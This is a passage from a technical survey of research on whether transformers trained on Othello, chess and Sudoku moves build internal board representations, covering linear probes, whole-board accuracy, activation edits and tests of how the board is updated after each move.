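Walker and Lyons also tried simpler versions of the recurrent updates. On the length-matched random games, replacing SLiCE's update with a diagonal one lowered the score by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on size. Mamba-2 scored 3 to 13 points below Mamba-3. The models in these pairs have different numbers of parameters, so the gaps may not come entirely from the updates. The two versions of Gated DeltaNet have the same number of parameters, and the one with the richer update scored higher with up to four layers and slightly lower with six.

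### Human games and random-play games

When a network learns from moves alone, the choice of training games also determines what its predictions mean. A network trained on human games gives almost no probability to illegal moves or to terrible legal ones. A researcher can't easily tell from its output alone whether it treats a terrible legal move as legal but bad, or wrongly as illegal.

Training on human games also puts little pressure on the network to distinguish rare legal moves from illegal ones. Suppose that five moves are legal and that a network trained on random play gives one of them a probability of 1% instead of the correct 20%. If it shares the remainder equally among the other four, its expected loss in that position rises by about 0.43. If people play a legal move only once in every 10,000 games that reach a position, and a network trained on their games underestimates it by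 the same factor of 20, its expected loss rises by only about 0.0002, some 2,000 times less. The human games contain some evidence that the move is legal, but learning this would barely reduce the loss.

Another advantage of random play is that every legal game has some chance of appearing in the training data. Human games cover a narrow part of the game tree, so a network may learn to predict them without learning a rule that matters elsewhere. Random games make the range condition easier to meet but don't guarantee it, because no training set comes close to covering the whole tree.

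This makes a random-play network the better choice for testing whether next-move training can produce the state machine. The championship version of Othello-GPT ranks an illegal square first more often than the random-play version, but it was also trained on far fewer games, so comparing the two doesn't show how much the type of game matters by itself. In chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that the choice of dataset significantly affected how often models broke the rules, although none of its models was sound.

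### Why next-move training produces a board

Even with random-play games, it is odd that a network encodes the whole board. The loss depends only on the predicted moves, and many discs have no effect on the next move, as in the position where only A1 is empty.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which training can lead a network to encode a disc after some move:

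- Direct learning: the disc helps to predict the very next move.
- Pre-caching: attention at later moves reads the activations from this one, so errors in later predictions also change what the network computes here.
- Circuit sharing: the network uses the same weights after every move, so a computation that it learned where the disc mattered also runs where it doesn't.

Rofin and colleagues test pre-caching with myopic training. A myopic network can still use earlier activations, but training blocks the signal that would adjust those activations to serve later predictions. They trained one 6-layer transformer normally on 5.12 million random-play Othello games, and another under this restriction. Probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic network.

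This suggests that the network represents much of the board because later predictions need it. But the comparison includes only one network of each kind, and the myopic one trained less stably and predicted moves less well, so some of the gap may reflect a weaker network. The two effects are hard to separate because myopic training also prevents a network from learning many methods that use several attention layers. In the doubling shortcut, for instance, the network must merge moves at earlier positions so that later positions can use the result, and a myopic network gets no training signal to do that.

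In a second experiment, Rofin and colleagues repeated the training run of the normal network and measured how much each of the three mechanisms moved it towards its final encoding of the 16 central squares. They counted a disc as useful if flipping its colour would change the set of legal next moves. For useful discs, direct learning contributed positively (95% interval 2.9 to 12.4, in the units of their measure). For the others, its contribution was indistinguishable from zero (−4.7 to 2.7), while pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) both contributed. Probes also decoded useful discs better than the others, and the gap grew in the later layers.

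Next-move training therefore leads a network to encode discs that don't affect the next move, but less reliably than discs that do. A faithful extraction needs both, because a disc that doesn't matter now may determine which moves are legal ten moves later. Probes are likely to make more errors on the discs that don't matter yet, and a single accuracy figure for the whole board would hide this difference.

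## Reading the board from the activations

Researchers test the read-out condition with probes, and the procedure has changed little since Li and colleagues applied it to Othello-GPT:

1. Run the trained network on many games and, after each prefix, store the vector of 512 numbers that one chosen layer produces.
2. Compute the true board after each prefix with a program, and label the vector with the contents of all 64 squares.
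3. For each square, train a probe to predict the label from the vector.
4. Measure the probes' accuracy on games they have not seen.
5. Repeat all this on an untrained network with random weights, to find out how well a probe can do without anything that the network learned.

For a linear probe, the classifier for square s is

p_s(x) = softmax(W_s x).

Here x is the stored vector, and W_s is a table of weights with three rows of 512, one row for each state the square can be in. Multiplying each row by x gives three scores, which softmax turns into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts W_s to raise the probability of the correct label. Each row is a direction in the space of activations, so the whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192 directions. Li and colleagues also used a non-linear probe, softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x)), in which ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. This extra step lets the probe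 combine facts in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

Training and test data need to be split with care because neighbouring positions in a game are nearly identical. Li and colleagues split individual pairs of vector and label at random, so a single game could supply both training and test examples. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested on 1,000 complete held-out games. *How High Is 0.6?* also used separate games to choose the layer, so its final scores are not inflated by picking a layer that happened to do well on the test games.

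### From black and white to mine and yours

Li and colleagues labelled each square as black, white or empty. Averaged over a game, slightly more than half the squares hold a disc, so a probe that always outputs "empty" is wrong 52.95% of the time. On an untrained network, the non-linear probe was wrong 26.2% of the time at the seventh layer. A probe that could identify occupied squares, which are easy to recover from the move list, but guessed their colours at random would do about as well, with an error rate of about 26.5%.

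The same probe's error fell to 1.7% on the random-play version of Othello-GPT, but never below 9.4% on the championship version. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and found a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points. Linear probes had errors above 20% at every layer, even on the random-play version, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

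Nanda and colleagues overturned that conclusion by labelling each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes on the same network reached 99.6% accuracy, up from 75%.

The difference follows from simple algebra. Let m be +1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where +1 means black. No weighted sum of m and t equals their product, so if the activations store m as a direction, a linear probe for "black" fails because the direction it needs reverses with every change of turn. A non-linear probe can multiply m and t, so the early non-linear probes seem to have done part of the calculation themselves.

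Nanda and colleagues assigned the labels by whether the move number is odd or even. This matches the side to move until a player passes, and then does not match it again until the next pass.

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained their own networks on randomly played games and obtained almost the same figures. The table shows the percentage of squares that probes read correctly after each layer of an 8-layer network.

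| Layer | Untrained, non-linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Trained, linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Trained, non-linear, black/white (Li and colleagues) | Trained, linear, mine/yours (Hazineh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5 | 78.1 | 88.7 | 90.8 |
| 2 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| 3 | 74.5 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 97.1 |
| 4 | 74.2 | 79.4 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| 5 | 74.0 | 78.9 | 97.6 | 99.1 |
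| 6 | 73.8 | 78.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 73.8 | 77.8 | 98.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 95.4 | 99.5 |

The network computes which squares are occupied very early. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy straight after the first layer's attention step. The later layers mostly improve the representation of the pieces' colours.

Hazineh and colleagues also trained smaller networks. One with a single layer and a single attention head still ranked a legal move first about 95% of the time. First-layer probes scored about the same whether the network had one, four or eight layers, so even a one-layer network yields a board that is roughly 91% correct. (Their interventions suggest that the one-layer networks do not use that board to choose moves.)

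### Why mine and yours

Hazineh and colleagues argue that the coding is natural because the rule for a legal move refers only to a player's own discs and the opponent's. The colours stay symmetric throughout the game, so the smallest machine for Othello does not record which discs are black. The linear code therefore matches that machine more closely than a black/white board would. This connection is an inference from the rules, and none of the probing experiments tested it.

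The network still encodes the colours, since non-linear probes recover them. It also has to encode whose turn it is, because that determines which discs are "mine".

The symmetry does not seem to be the whole explanation, because swapping the colours of the pieces in chess changes the legal moves. For example, a white pawn on e2 can advance to e4, but a black pawn on e2 can only move to the first rank. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) nevertheless reports that linear probes on chess networks work with mine/yours labels and fail with white/black ones. Perhaps it is enough that most chess rules, such as those for captures, are the same for both sides.

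Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, handled the change of turn by training two sets of 64 linear probes, one for positions at White's moves and one for positions at Black's. Each probe classifies its square as having one of 13 possible contents. The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in an 8-layer network, but a 16-layer network did not reach a similar level until layer 12, so the number of layers needed before the board becomes readable isn't fixed.

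Chess probes can guess many pieces from how far the game has gone, because those pieces stay on their starting squares for much of the game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* checked for this by leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported pieces that are correct with the share of actual pieces that the probe finds. The linear probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, so these guesses explain little of its success.

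*How High Is 0.6?* applies a similar check to Othello. It compares probes with a floor, the score achievable from simple information without the computation in question. The strongest floor uses where players placed discs but ignores flips. The percentages in the paper imply that this gets about 80% of squares right with black/white labels, while the linear probe scored 74.5% with the same labels. With mine/yours labels, the linear probe scored 98.6% and closed 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. A non-linear probe did no better, so its extra step had little left to compute.

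The choice of baseline matters because a weak one is easy to beat. Nanda and colleagues report that linear probes on an untrained network got 34 to 37% of squares right. Always answering "empty" would get about 47%, so the untrained-network baseline understates what a probe can do without a trained network.

### How many whole boards are right

All these accuracies are averages over single squares, but a state machine works with whole states. One wrong disc means a different state, often with different legal moves. After "D3, C5", Black's legal moves are B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6. Suppose a probe reads the white disc on D5 as black and gets every other square right. It scores 63 out of 64, or 98.4%. On the board it reads, however, Black's legal moves would be B5, B6, E6, F5 and F6, which leaves out two legal moves (C6 and D6) and adds two illegal ones (B5 and F5).

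Exact-state accuracy is therefore the relevant figure. If errors on different squares were independent, the share of fully correct boards would be a⁶⁴, where a is the per-square accuracy. Even without independence, the average number of wrong squares sets a lower limit on that share. At 99% per square, a board has 0.64 wrong squares on average, so at most 64% of boards can contain an error and at least 36% must be fully correct.

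| Squares correct | Wrong squares per board | Boards correct if errors are independent | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.3% | 1.09 | 33% | 0% |
| 99.0% | 0.64 | 53% | 36% |
| 99.6% | 0.26 | 77% | 74% |

The share of boards decoded without a mistake can be no higher than the per-square accuracy, and it reaches that limit only if all the errors fall on a few completely misread boards. Errors probably cluster to some extent, because a single Othello move can flip several discs in a line, so the true share is likely to be above the estimate that assumes independent errors. The best published probes could therefore decode anywhere from about three quarters of boards to nearly all of them without a mistake.

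None of the Othello-GPT studies above gives the share as a number. Cao and colleagues tested linear probes on 58,000 positions from 1,000 unseen games, but again report only averages over squares: 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% for the last three layers. Nanda and colleagues come closest. They applied their probes at every layer, looked for the first layer at which all 64 squares were right, and plotted how often no layer gave a correct board, which became more common towards the end of the game. This measure is still less strict than the read-out condition, because the correct board can come from any of eight layers, while the condition requires one fixed decoder.

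The late decline makes sense because occupancy is easy to decode and colour is hard. An Othello board has only a few discs at the start and about sixty at the end, so late positions have more colours to get wrong. Errors also depend on how recently a disc changed. Li and colleagues found that probes of moderate size read a square best when its contents had been unchanged for some time, but not too long. A test that reports only a whole-game average would mix these easy and hard cases.

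For chess, Walker and Lyons report whole-board accuracy, but their networks learned from state labels. On full-length random games, their six-layer transformer got all 64 squares right after 81.25% of prefixes. If its errors were independent across squares, its per-square accuracy would be about 99.7%, which makes the problem sound much closer to solved.

### Which variables the network uses

A linear probe treats its 192 directions as unrelated, so it might learn one code for "mine" on C4 and an entirely different one for "mine" on C5. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether the directions share parts. Their probe learns a vector r_s for each square and a vector f_c for each content (mine, yours or empty). A linear map M turns the activations x into a matrix B = M(x), and the score for content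 c on square s is

r_sᵀ B f_c.

The probe uses the same three content vectors for every square. With square vectors of 52 numbers and content vectors of two, it reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, while the linear probe has 98,304. Compressing the linear probe to the same size by ordinary methods reduced its accuracy to 85%, so the smaller probe's accuracy depends on separating square from content.

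The probe's square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although its design does not encode which squares are adjacent. When Lee and colleagues looked up the vectors nearest to each square's vector, about 60% belonged to neighbouring squares on the board. To test how much of this came from the network, they trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, which they made from real game positions by adding up random vectors representing the contents of each square. The distance in rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors for Othello-GPT, and 24% for the artificial activations. Some of the geometry therefore comes from the probe's design and the statistics of the game.

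One compact decoder can therefore read every per-square variable of a factored state machine. But Lee and colleagues had to choose the factors in advance, and they do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores squares and their contents separately.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an 8-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions, and it solved 97.5% of unseen puzzles. They then gave it the starting digits of a puzzle and trained linear probes to read the digit in each cell. This obvious choice of variables turned out to be the wrong one, and the probes' accuracy levelled off at about 80%.

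That would suggest a poor copy of the grid by the standards of the Othello work. Kniazev and Fijalkow also tested whether probes could tell if a given digit appears in a given row, column or 3 × 3 box. With 27 such groups and nine digits, this took 243 yes-or-no probes. In the middle layers, these probes were right about every group at once.

The rules also explain this choice. Whether a digit may go in an empty cell depends only on the digits already in its row, column and box. Take a grid with 5s in row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4, and 3s in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. Exchanging these 3s and 5s changes all four cells but leaves the same digits in every row, column and box. The same placements remain valid, so a network that only has to follow the rules doesn't need to distinguish the two grids. In this respect the cell contents resemble the colours black and white in Othello,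 which a human observer sees first even though applying the rules takes less information.

The Sudoku probes also show that a fixed decoder can fail while the information remains. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained them on the starting position and then applied them unchanged as the network filled the grid. The share of fully correct readings fell towards zero, but the probes still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly. The cut-off between "present" and "absent" had become wrong because most digits are present in most groups of a nearly full grid. A decoder that adjusts its cut-off as the grid fills would probably fix this. The experiment covers one network and one kind of puzzle, so it doesn't show how often fixed decoders fail this way.

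### What a successful probe leaves open

A successful probe shows that the board can be decoded from the activations, at least on games like those in the test. But the researcher decides which states the probe can output. If those states describe only single cells, the probe can't show that the network uses groups of cells, so a failed probe is weak evidence that information is missing.

A probe can also succeed on a network that treats the same position as two different states when it is reached by different move orders. The probe is trained to give the same reading for every move order that leads to a board, even if the activations differ.

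Another worry is that the probe computes the board itself. The move list determines the board, so any activations that preserve the list trivially contain the board. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and reconstruct the position from the activations of a network that had only copied its input.

Untrained controls partly address this worry. The non-linear probe that read 98.3% of squares correctly from the trained network managed only about 74% on random weights, so it had not learned to compute the board from the move list by itself. But a trained network could still store the moves in a form that is easier to decode than a random network's, without computing the flips. The floor in *How High Is 0.6?* rules out the simplest version of this possibility, in which the network stores only where players placed their discs.

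Restricting the probe to a weighted sum is a stronger safeguard, but not a complete one. A linear probe can read occupancy even though the network has done little more than add up its inputs. It could also assemble a correct colour from many partial clues, such as which of two moves came first, when no later layer of the network combines them that way. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider linear probes inadequate for related reasons. Still, a linear probe closes 92% of the gap above the floor, so the network itself must have computed most of the flips in random-play games.

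In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid the weaknesses of probes by comparing networks with each other. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. When trained on the full set of random-play games, all seven ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's, without using information about which activations came from the same position. They call the result "unsupervised grounding" and describe it as up to 99% accurate.

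That figure is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely the vectors of two models point in the same direction after the mapping. It is not the accuracy of a decoded board, because the calculation doesn't use the true board. The unsupervised similarities in the paper's main table run from 72.6% to 97.2%, and they come from models trained on only 20,000 games. On random-play games, models trained on that little data still ranked an illegal move first between 27% and 38% of the time. Bart and Mistral, the pair with the highest similarity, each did so about a third of the time. Two networks can evidently resemble each other closely before either has learned the rules, so the similarity is much weaker evidence of a board than the linear probes provide.

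Of the probing experiments, one by Nanda and colleagues comes closest to testing transitions. They trained linear probes to identify the discs that the latest move had flipped. The probes reached an F1 score of 0.97, so the activations contain the change as well as the resulting board. But the probes read the flips and the board separately after each prefix, so their results don't show that the network obtained the new board by applying the flips to the old one. Shuffling the test prefixes so that no position followed from the one before it would not change any of the scores.

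## Testing whether the model uses the decoded board

Researchers test the use condition by changing the stored board but not the move list, then checking whether the model predicts the moves that are legal on the new board.

### One edit, step by step

After "D3, C5", turning the white disc on D5 black would change Black's legal moves from B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6 to B5, B6, E6, F5 and F6. The method of Li and colleagues tests whether Othello-GPT's predictions follow that change:

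1. Run the network up to layer 4 and take the vector x at the last move.
2. Write down the target board B′, which differs from the real one only at D5.
3. Work out how each of the 512 numbers in x affects the probe's loss L, which is low when the probe reads B′. Then shift the numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is the step size. Repeat this until the probe reads D5 as black. The probe's own weights stay fixed.
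4. Run the next layer on the changed vector, edit the result in the same way, and continue to layer 8.
5. Compare the network's ranking of moves with the legal moves on B′.

The comparison uses the network's N highest-ranked moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′ (five here). The error is the number of these moves that are illegal on B′ plus the number of legal moves missing from them. If the edit had no effect, the top five would still be the old legal moves. They would wrongly include C6 and D6 and leave out B5 and F5, for an error of 4. The baseline is the average error over many positions when nothing is edited.

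Both lists have N entries, so each wrong inclusion comes with one omission, and a failed edit has an error of at least 2. An average error of 0.12 therefore means at least 94% of edits produced exactly the right list.

### Flipping and erasing discs

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that lead to boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that lead to boards no legal game can reach. The second set is the harder test, because no training game could have produced those boards. Nanda and colleagues later replaced the gradient steps with one addition per layer, x′ = x + αw, where w is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. The results below are all for the random-play version of Othello-GPT.

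| Edit | Source | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable board | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Flip a disc after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Remove the "just flipped" signal from a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

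Erasing a disc contradicts the move list, since a square stays occupied once someone plays there. The network's top-ranked moves still matched the edited board at least 99% of the time.

The first two rows may not be fully distinct. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, report that the original experiment's code allows flips that lead to unreachable boards. They made 1,000 flips themselves and searched exhaustively for games ending on each edited board. They found 441 boards reachable and 555 unreachable, and could not settle the other four. Edits worked about equally well on both kinds, so a few mislabelled boards would hardly change the result.

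These experiments are good evidence that the decoded board affects the predicted moves, but they do not rule out other influences. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's ranking gave the right moves. From about move 30, the moves were increasingly often right at an earlier layer than the board. The pattern remained when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the discs that make each legal move legal. So the network probably has some way of finding legal moves late in the game without using the full board, perhaps because most empty squares are legal by then. However, flips after move 30 still worked, so the board also matters late in the game.

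### Which layers to edit, and how strongly

Editing many layers at once makes a result harder to interpret, because the experimenter keeps overriding what the network computes in between. Li and colleagues did this because a flipped disc kept its new colour only when they repeated the flip at later layers. When they flipped it only after layer 5, the probe decoded the original colour again after layer 6, because attention had brought in information from earlier moves, whose vectors still encoded the old board.

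Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time. Their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although probes decoded the board almost perfectly there. Edits also failed in a one-layer network, but worked in a network with four layers and a single attention head.

Brodjian and colleagues found a similar pattern with stricter measures. Their edit index, computed only on the squares whose legality the edit changes, is +1 if the predictions there match the edited board and −1 if they match the original. In a newly trained 8-layer network, a single linear edit reached +0.82. Linear edits worked best after layer 4 and failed from layer 6 onwards.

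They then blocked attention in the last layers, so that those layers could not use information from earlier moves. Blocking it in layers 7 and 8 raised the loss by only 0.013, while starting the block at layer 5 or earlier raised it by more than 0.258. By about layer 5, therefore, the network has already taken most of the information it uses from the move list, and the remaining layers turn that into predicted moves. An edit after layer 6 comes too late because those layers have already used the old board. The failure of such late edits also counts against the suspicion that the added vector simply writes new moves into the output, since in that case it should work best in the last layer.

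Another of their methods replaces the whole vector at the last move. They trained a small network to produce activations from a board, then inserted its output for the edited board. Replacing the vector after layer 5 gave an index of +0.81, so the board alone supplies most of what the later layers need from that vector. But the error over all predicted probabilities fell by only 62%. The error count can't detect such a shortfall, because it depends only on which moves rank highest. That matters for the output condition, which concerns the set of moves the network allows.

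The choice of edit strength can also make the result look better than it is. In *MetaOthello*, the experimenters multiply each added direction by 5, a value they describe as not fully optimised. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that edits to a chess network should shrink exponentially as the move list grows to keep its output valid. A researcher who tries many strengths and reports the best has shown that some edit along the probe's direction works, which is less than the use condition requires. Brodjian and colleagues checked their choices by picking the layer and strength on separate validation edits, and their conclusions held.

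### Boards that decode but resist editing

Brodjian and colleagues also trained the same design on three simplified versions of Othello. In two of them, a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. One of these two has no flipping, and neither does the third version. The table gives the edit index for three methods and the probe's skill, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the most common content of each square.

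| Rules | Linear probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Replaced vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

The boards are hardest to edit in the two games where they are easiest to decode. In the last game, every playthrough fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so the square alone determines the colour of its disc. The smallest state machine for that game therefore records only which squares are occupied. A probe can still decode the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but training did not require the network to represent a disc's colour separately from its square.

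The third row is more puzzling, because colours do affect which moves are legal in that game. The editing method seems partly responsible for the failure. Replacing the vector worked, with an index of +0.86, when the replacement network was trained only on positions from the same point in the game, but the probe-based edits still failed. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network does not use the decoded board, since the probe may have found directions that carry the information but don't control the output.

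They propose that flipping makes the board a complicated function of the move list, so it is worthwhile for the network to compute the board once and predict from it. Without flips, a disc's colour depends only on who placed it, and the network can get that directly from the list. This is still a hypothesis, but it suggests that standard Othello is an unusually favourable case for finding a decoded board that the network uses to predict moves.

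### Two sets of rules in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato trained 8-layer networks on two rule sets at once, with 20 million random-play games from each. Standard Othello, which they call Classic, shares its move names with the two variants described earlier, NoMidFlip (which differs only in its flips) and DelFlank (which differs in all its rules). Nothing in the input identifies the game.

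For each game, they trained separate linear probes on the mixed network. The probe directions for Classic and NoMidFlip were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers (1 means that two directions are identical). For Classic and DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. They then edited boards in one game by adding directions from the other game's probe at all eight layers. These edits changed the predicted moves almost as well as edits using the game's own probe, even for DelFlank. The network therefore stores the boards of both games in largely the same form and uses that form to predict moves in both.

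A third variant, Iago, keeps the rules of Othello but gives every square a different move name, so its state machine is the same as Classic's with the moves relabelled. The probe directions for Iago and Classic had a similarity of only about 0.03, but this rose to 0.98 after one rotation per layer.

A rotation of a 512-dimensional space has about 131,000 free parameters, so it can bring even unrelated directions close together. The best rotation for shuffled probes gave 0.68, which serves as the chance level. The real boards match much better than that, but the rise from 0.03 overstates how much of the match the network learned.

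The experimenters also tested whether the network could predict moves from the rotated activations. They fitted one rotation to activations from all layers, fed the network Classic games, and rotated the activations at a single layer. The network then predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, except when they rotated at layer 8. Without the rotation, its predictions were much worse than if it had given every move the same probability. This is stronger evidence than the similarity figure because it shows that later layers can use the rotated state.

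Classic and NoMidFlip are harder to handle because the same prefix can stand for a different board in each game. If a move flanks three discs in a line, Classic flips all three and NoMidFlip leaves the middle one. The sequence may still remain legal in both games for many moves. The best prediction averages the move probabilities from the two games, weighted by how likely each game is to have produced the prefix. Suppose both are equally likely, Classic allows five moves, NoMidFlip allows four, and they share three. Each shared move should get a probability of ½ × ⅕ + ½ × ¼ = 22.5%. Each of the two moves legal only in Classic should get 10%, and the one legal only in NoMidFlip should get 12.5%.

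A state machine for the mixture must therefore keep two full states, one for each game, until a move rules one out. A single board with a label for the rules is not enough, because after an ambiguous prefix either label could be right. To get the probabilities exactly right, the machine must also track how much weight to give each game. In random play, a prefix is less likely under a game that offered more choices along the way, so two prefixes can lead to the same pair of boards but require different weights.

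*MetaOthello* finds something close to this in the network. Probes could estimate the probability of each game with about 90% reliability from layer 5 onwards. They could also recover the NoMidFlip board after ambiguous prefixes, but their accuracy on the squares where the two boards differ fell as the game went on. Adding a "NoMidFlip" direction at layer 5 moved the model's predictions towards that game but barely changed how well probes recovered its board.

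The experimenters traced the choice of game to a small group of components in layers 4 and 5. They steered these components on new ambiguous prefixes and looked at the moves legal in only one of the games. Classic's share of the probability on those moves was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards Classic, and 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Steering a similar component outside the group had no effect. A decoder that reads only a board would fail the output condition on this network, because the allowed moves also depend on which rules apply.

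The network did not keep both boards when ambiguity was rare. Of 20 million DelFlank games, only about 19 should still be legal in Classic at move 10. On longer prefixes that were legal in both games, layer-5 probes decoded the Classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 2 raised DelFlank accuracy to 77%. This is also a failure of range, because the full machine for the mixture includes those DelFlank states but training rarely required the network to track them.

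### Removing pieces in chess

In 2024, Karvonen edited the boards represented inside his chess networks, and the networks produced moves that were legal on the changed boards. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) measured how completely such edits work in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*. They trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games played by people and bots, with each move written as separate start and end squares. In each test, they took the square the network ranked first and, if a piece stood there, erased it from the network's internal board by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece.

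Each edit's score is the total probability the network puts on continuations that are legal on the board without the piece. With no edit, this averaged 41.0%, because the network's top-ranked move had become illegal. The edit raised it to 88.8%. On real boards the unedited network puts 99.7% on legal continuations, so the edit closed about four fifths of the gap. A random vector of the same length left the top-ranked move unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the size of the edit alone doesn't explain its effect.

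The 88% that Davis and colleagues call a success rate is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked. After an edit, the network still put 11.2% of its probability on illegal continuations, compared with 0.3% normally. Results varied a lot between edits, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. Edits using directions from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features, did only slightly better than no edit.

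One of their examples shows that legality is a low standard, because the edited network made a legal choice that a network with this training would not be expected to make. After e2e4 d7d5, the network gave the capture on d5 a probability of 75.8%. They then edited its representation of the board so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5, as they do after e2e4 e7e5. The capture lost almost all its probability, and the network put 76% on moving the pawn from d2. That pawn has legal moves, but in human games the usual continuation is the knight move g1f3.

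Success on ordinary positions may not carry over to difficult ones either. "Searching for legal games that force an illegal move" explains that, in other chess networks, the boards decoded by probes were nearly independent of the moves the networks predicted.

### One prediction at a time

All the error figures above score only the next move. Suppose an edit turns D5 black after "D3, C5" and the network correctly ranks B5 among the legal moves. It has used the edited disc once. If Black then plays B5, C5 also turns black under the rules, because it lies between B5 and D5. But to predict the following move, the network processes the whole move list again, and those moves still leave D5 white. A test of a single prediction cannot show how the network gets from one board to the next, which determines whether the edit survives.

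## Testing whether the board is updated by the rules of the game

A direct test of the transition condition, d(sa) = U(a, d(s)), would decode the board after a prefix s and use a program to apply the next move a to it. The test would then compare the result with the board the probe decodes after the network receives a. Only cases where the probe misreads a board are informative, because two correctly decoded boards pass the test however the network computed them.

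Suppose that after "D3, C5" the probe misreads the white disc on D5 as black, and that Black then plays F6. This move flips E5 and does not change D5, whatever its colour. If the network updates a stored board, the probe should therefore still read D5 as black. If the network instead recomputes the board from the whole move list, the error need not recur.

The program has to compute a new prediction after every move, because the rules can also remove an error. If White replies with F5, only E5 flips on the true board, because it lies between F5 and White's disc on D5. On the misread board, White's nearest disc in that row is on C5, so both E5 and D5 flip. The two boards are now identical, so a correct reading no longer counts against a stored state.

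Naturally occurring errors are hard to interpret. The probe may have decoded a correct board incorrectly, in which case the network has no error to carry forward. A network that recomputes the board from the move list after each move may also repeat an error, because the list has barely changed, and the recomputed board would then look like a stored one.

Cao and colleagues come closest to this comparison. They collected 1,000 moves, between moves 10 and 34, that each flip exactly one disc, and decoded the board before and after. They also gave the network a different legal move from each position, one that could not affect the disc in question. The probe's preference for "mine" over "yours" on that disc differed between the two moves by 13.98 on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of about a million in the odds. The decoded disc therefore changes colour when the rules require it. But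 they did not single out misread boards, so a network that recomputes every board would give the same result. (The probe had also seen most of these games in training.)

### Stored boards and recomputed boards

At each layer of a transformer, the vector at one move can use information from earlier moves only as computed by the layer below. If the network completes its board at layer 6, the completed board after move 20 is available to move 21 only at layer 7, too late to help complete the board after move 21 at layer 6. A reader commenting on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) concluded that whatever the network takes from past positions must be only partly computed.

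An edit could show how much of the board it takes from them, because the experimenter knows exactly which error the activations contain:

1. Turn D5 black in the network's vector at the last move of "D3, C5".
2. Keep the edited vector in place and give the network Black's next move, F6.
3. Decode the board at the new move. If D5 is still black, the network took that disc from the board it held one move earlier. If D5 is white again, it took the disc from earlier moves, which the edit did not touch.
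4. Repeat the test with a move that is legal only on the edited board, such as B5, and check whether C5 turns black too, as the rules would require.

Without the second step, the network would process the move list again and lose the edit. The choice of layer also matters, because an edit after layer 6 can reach later moves only through attention in layers 7 and 8. If that edit disappeared, we would learn little about how the network builds the board in the earlier layers.

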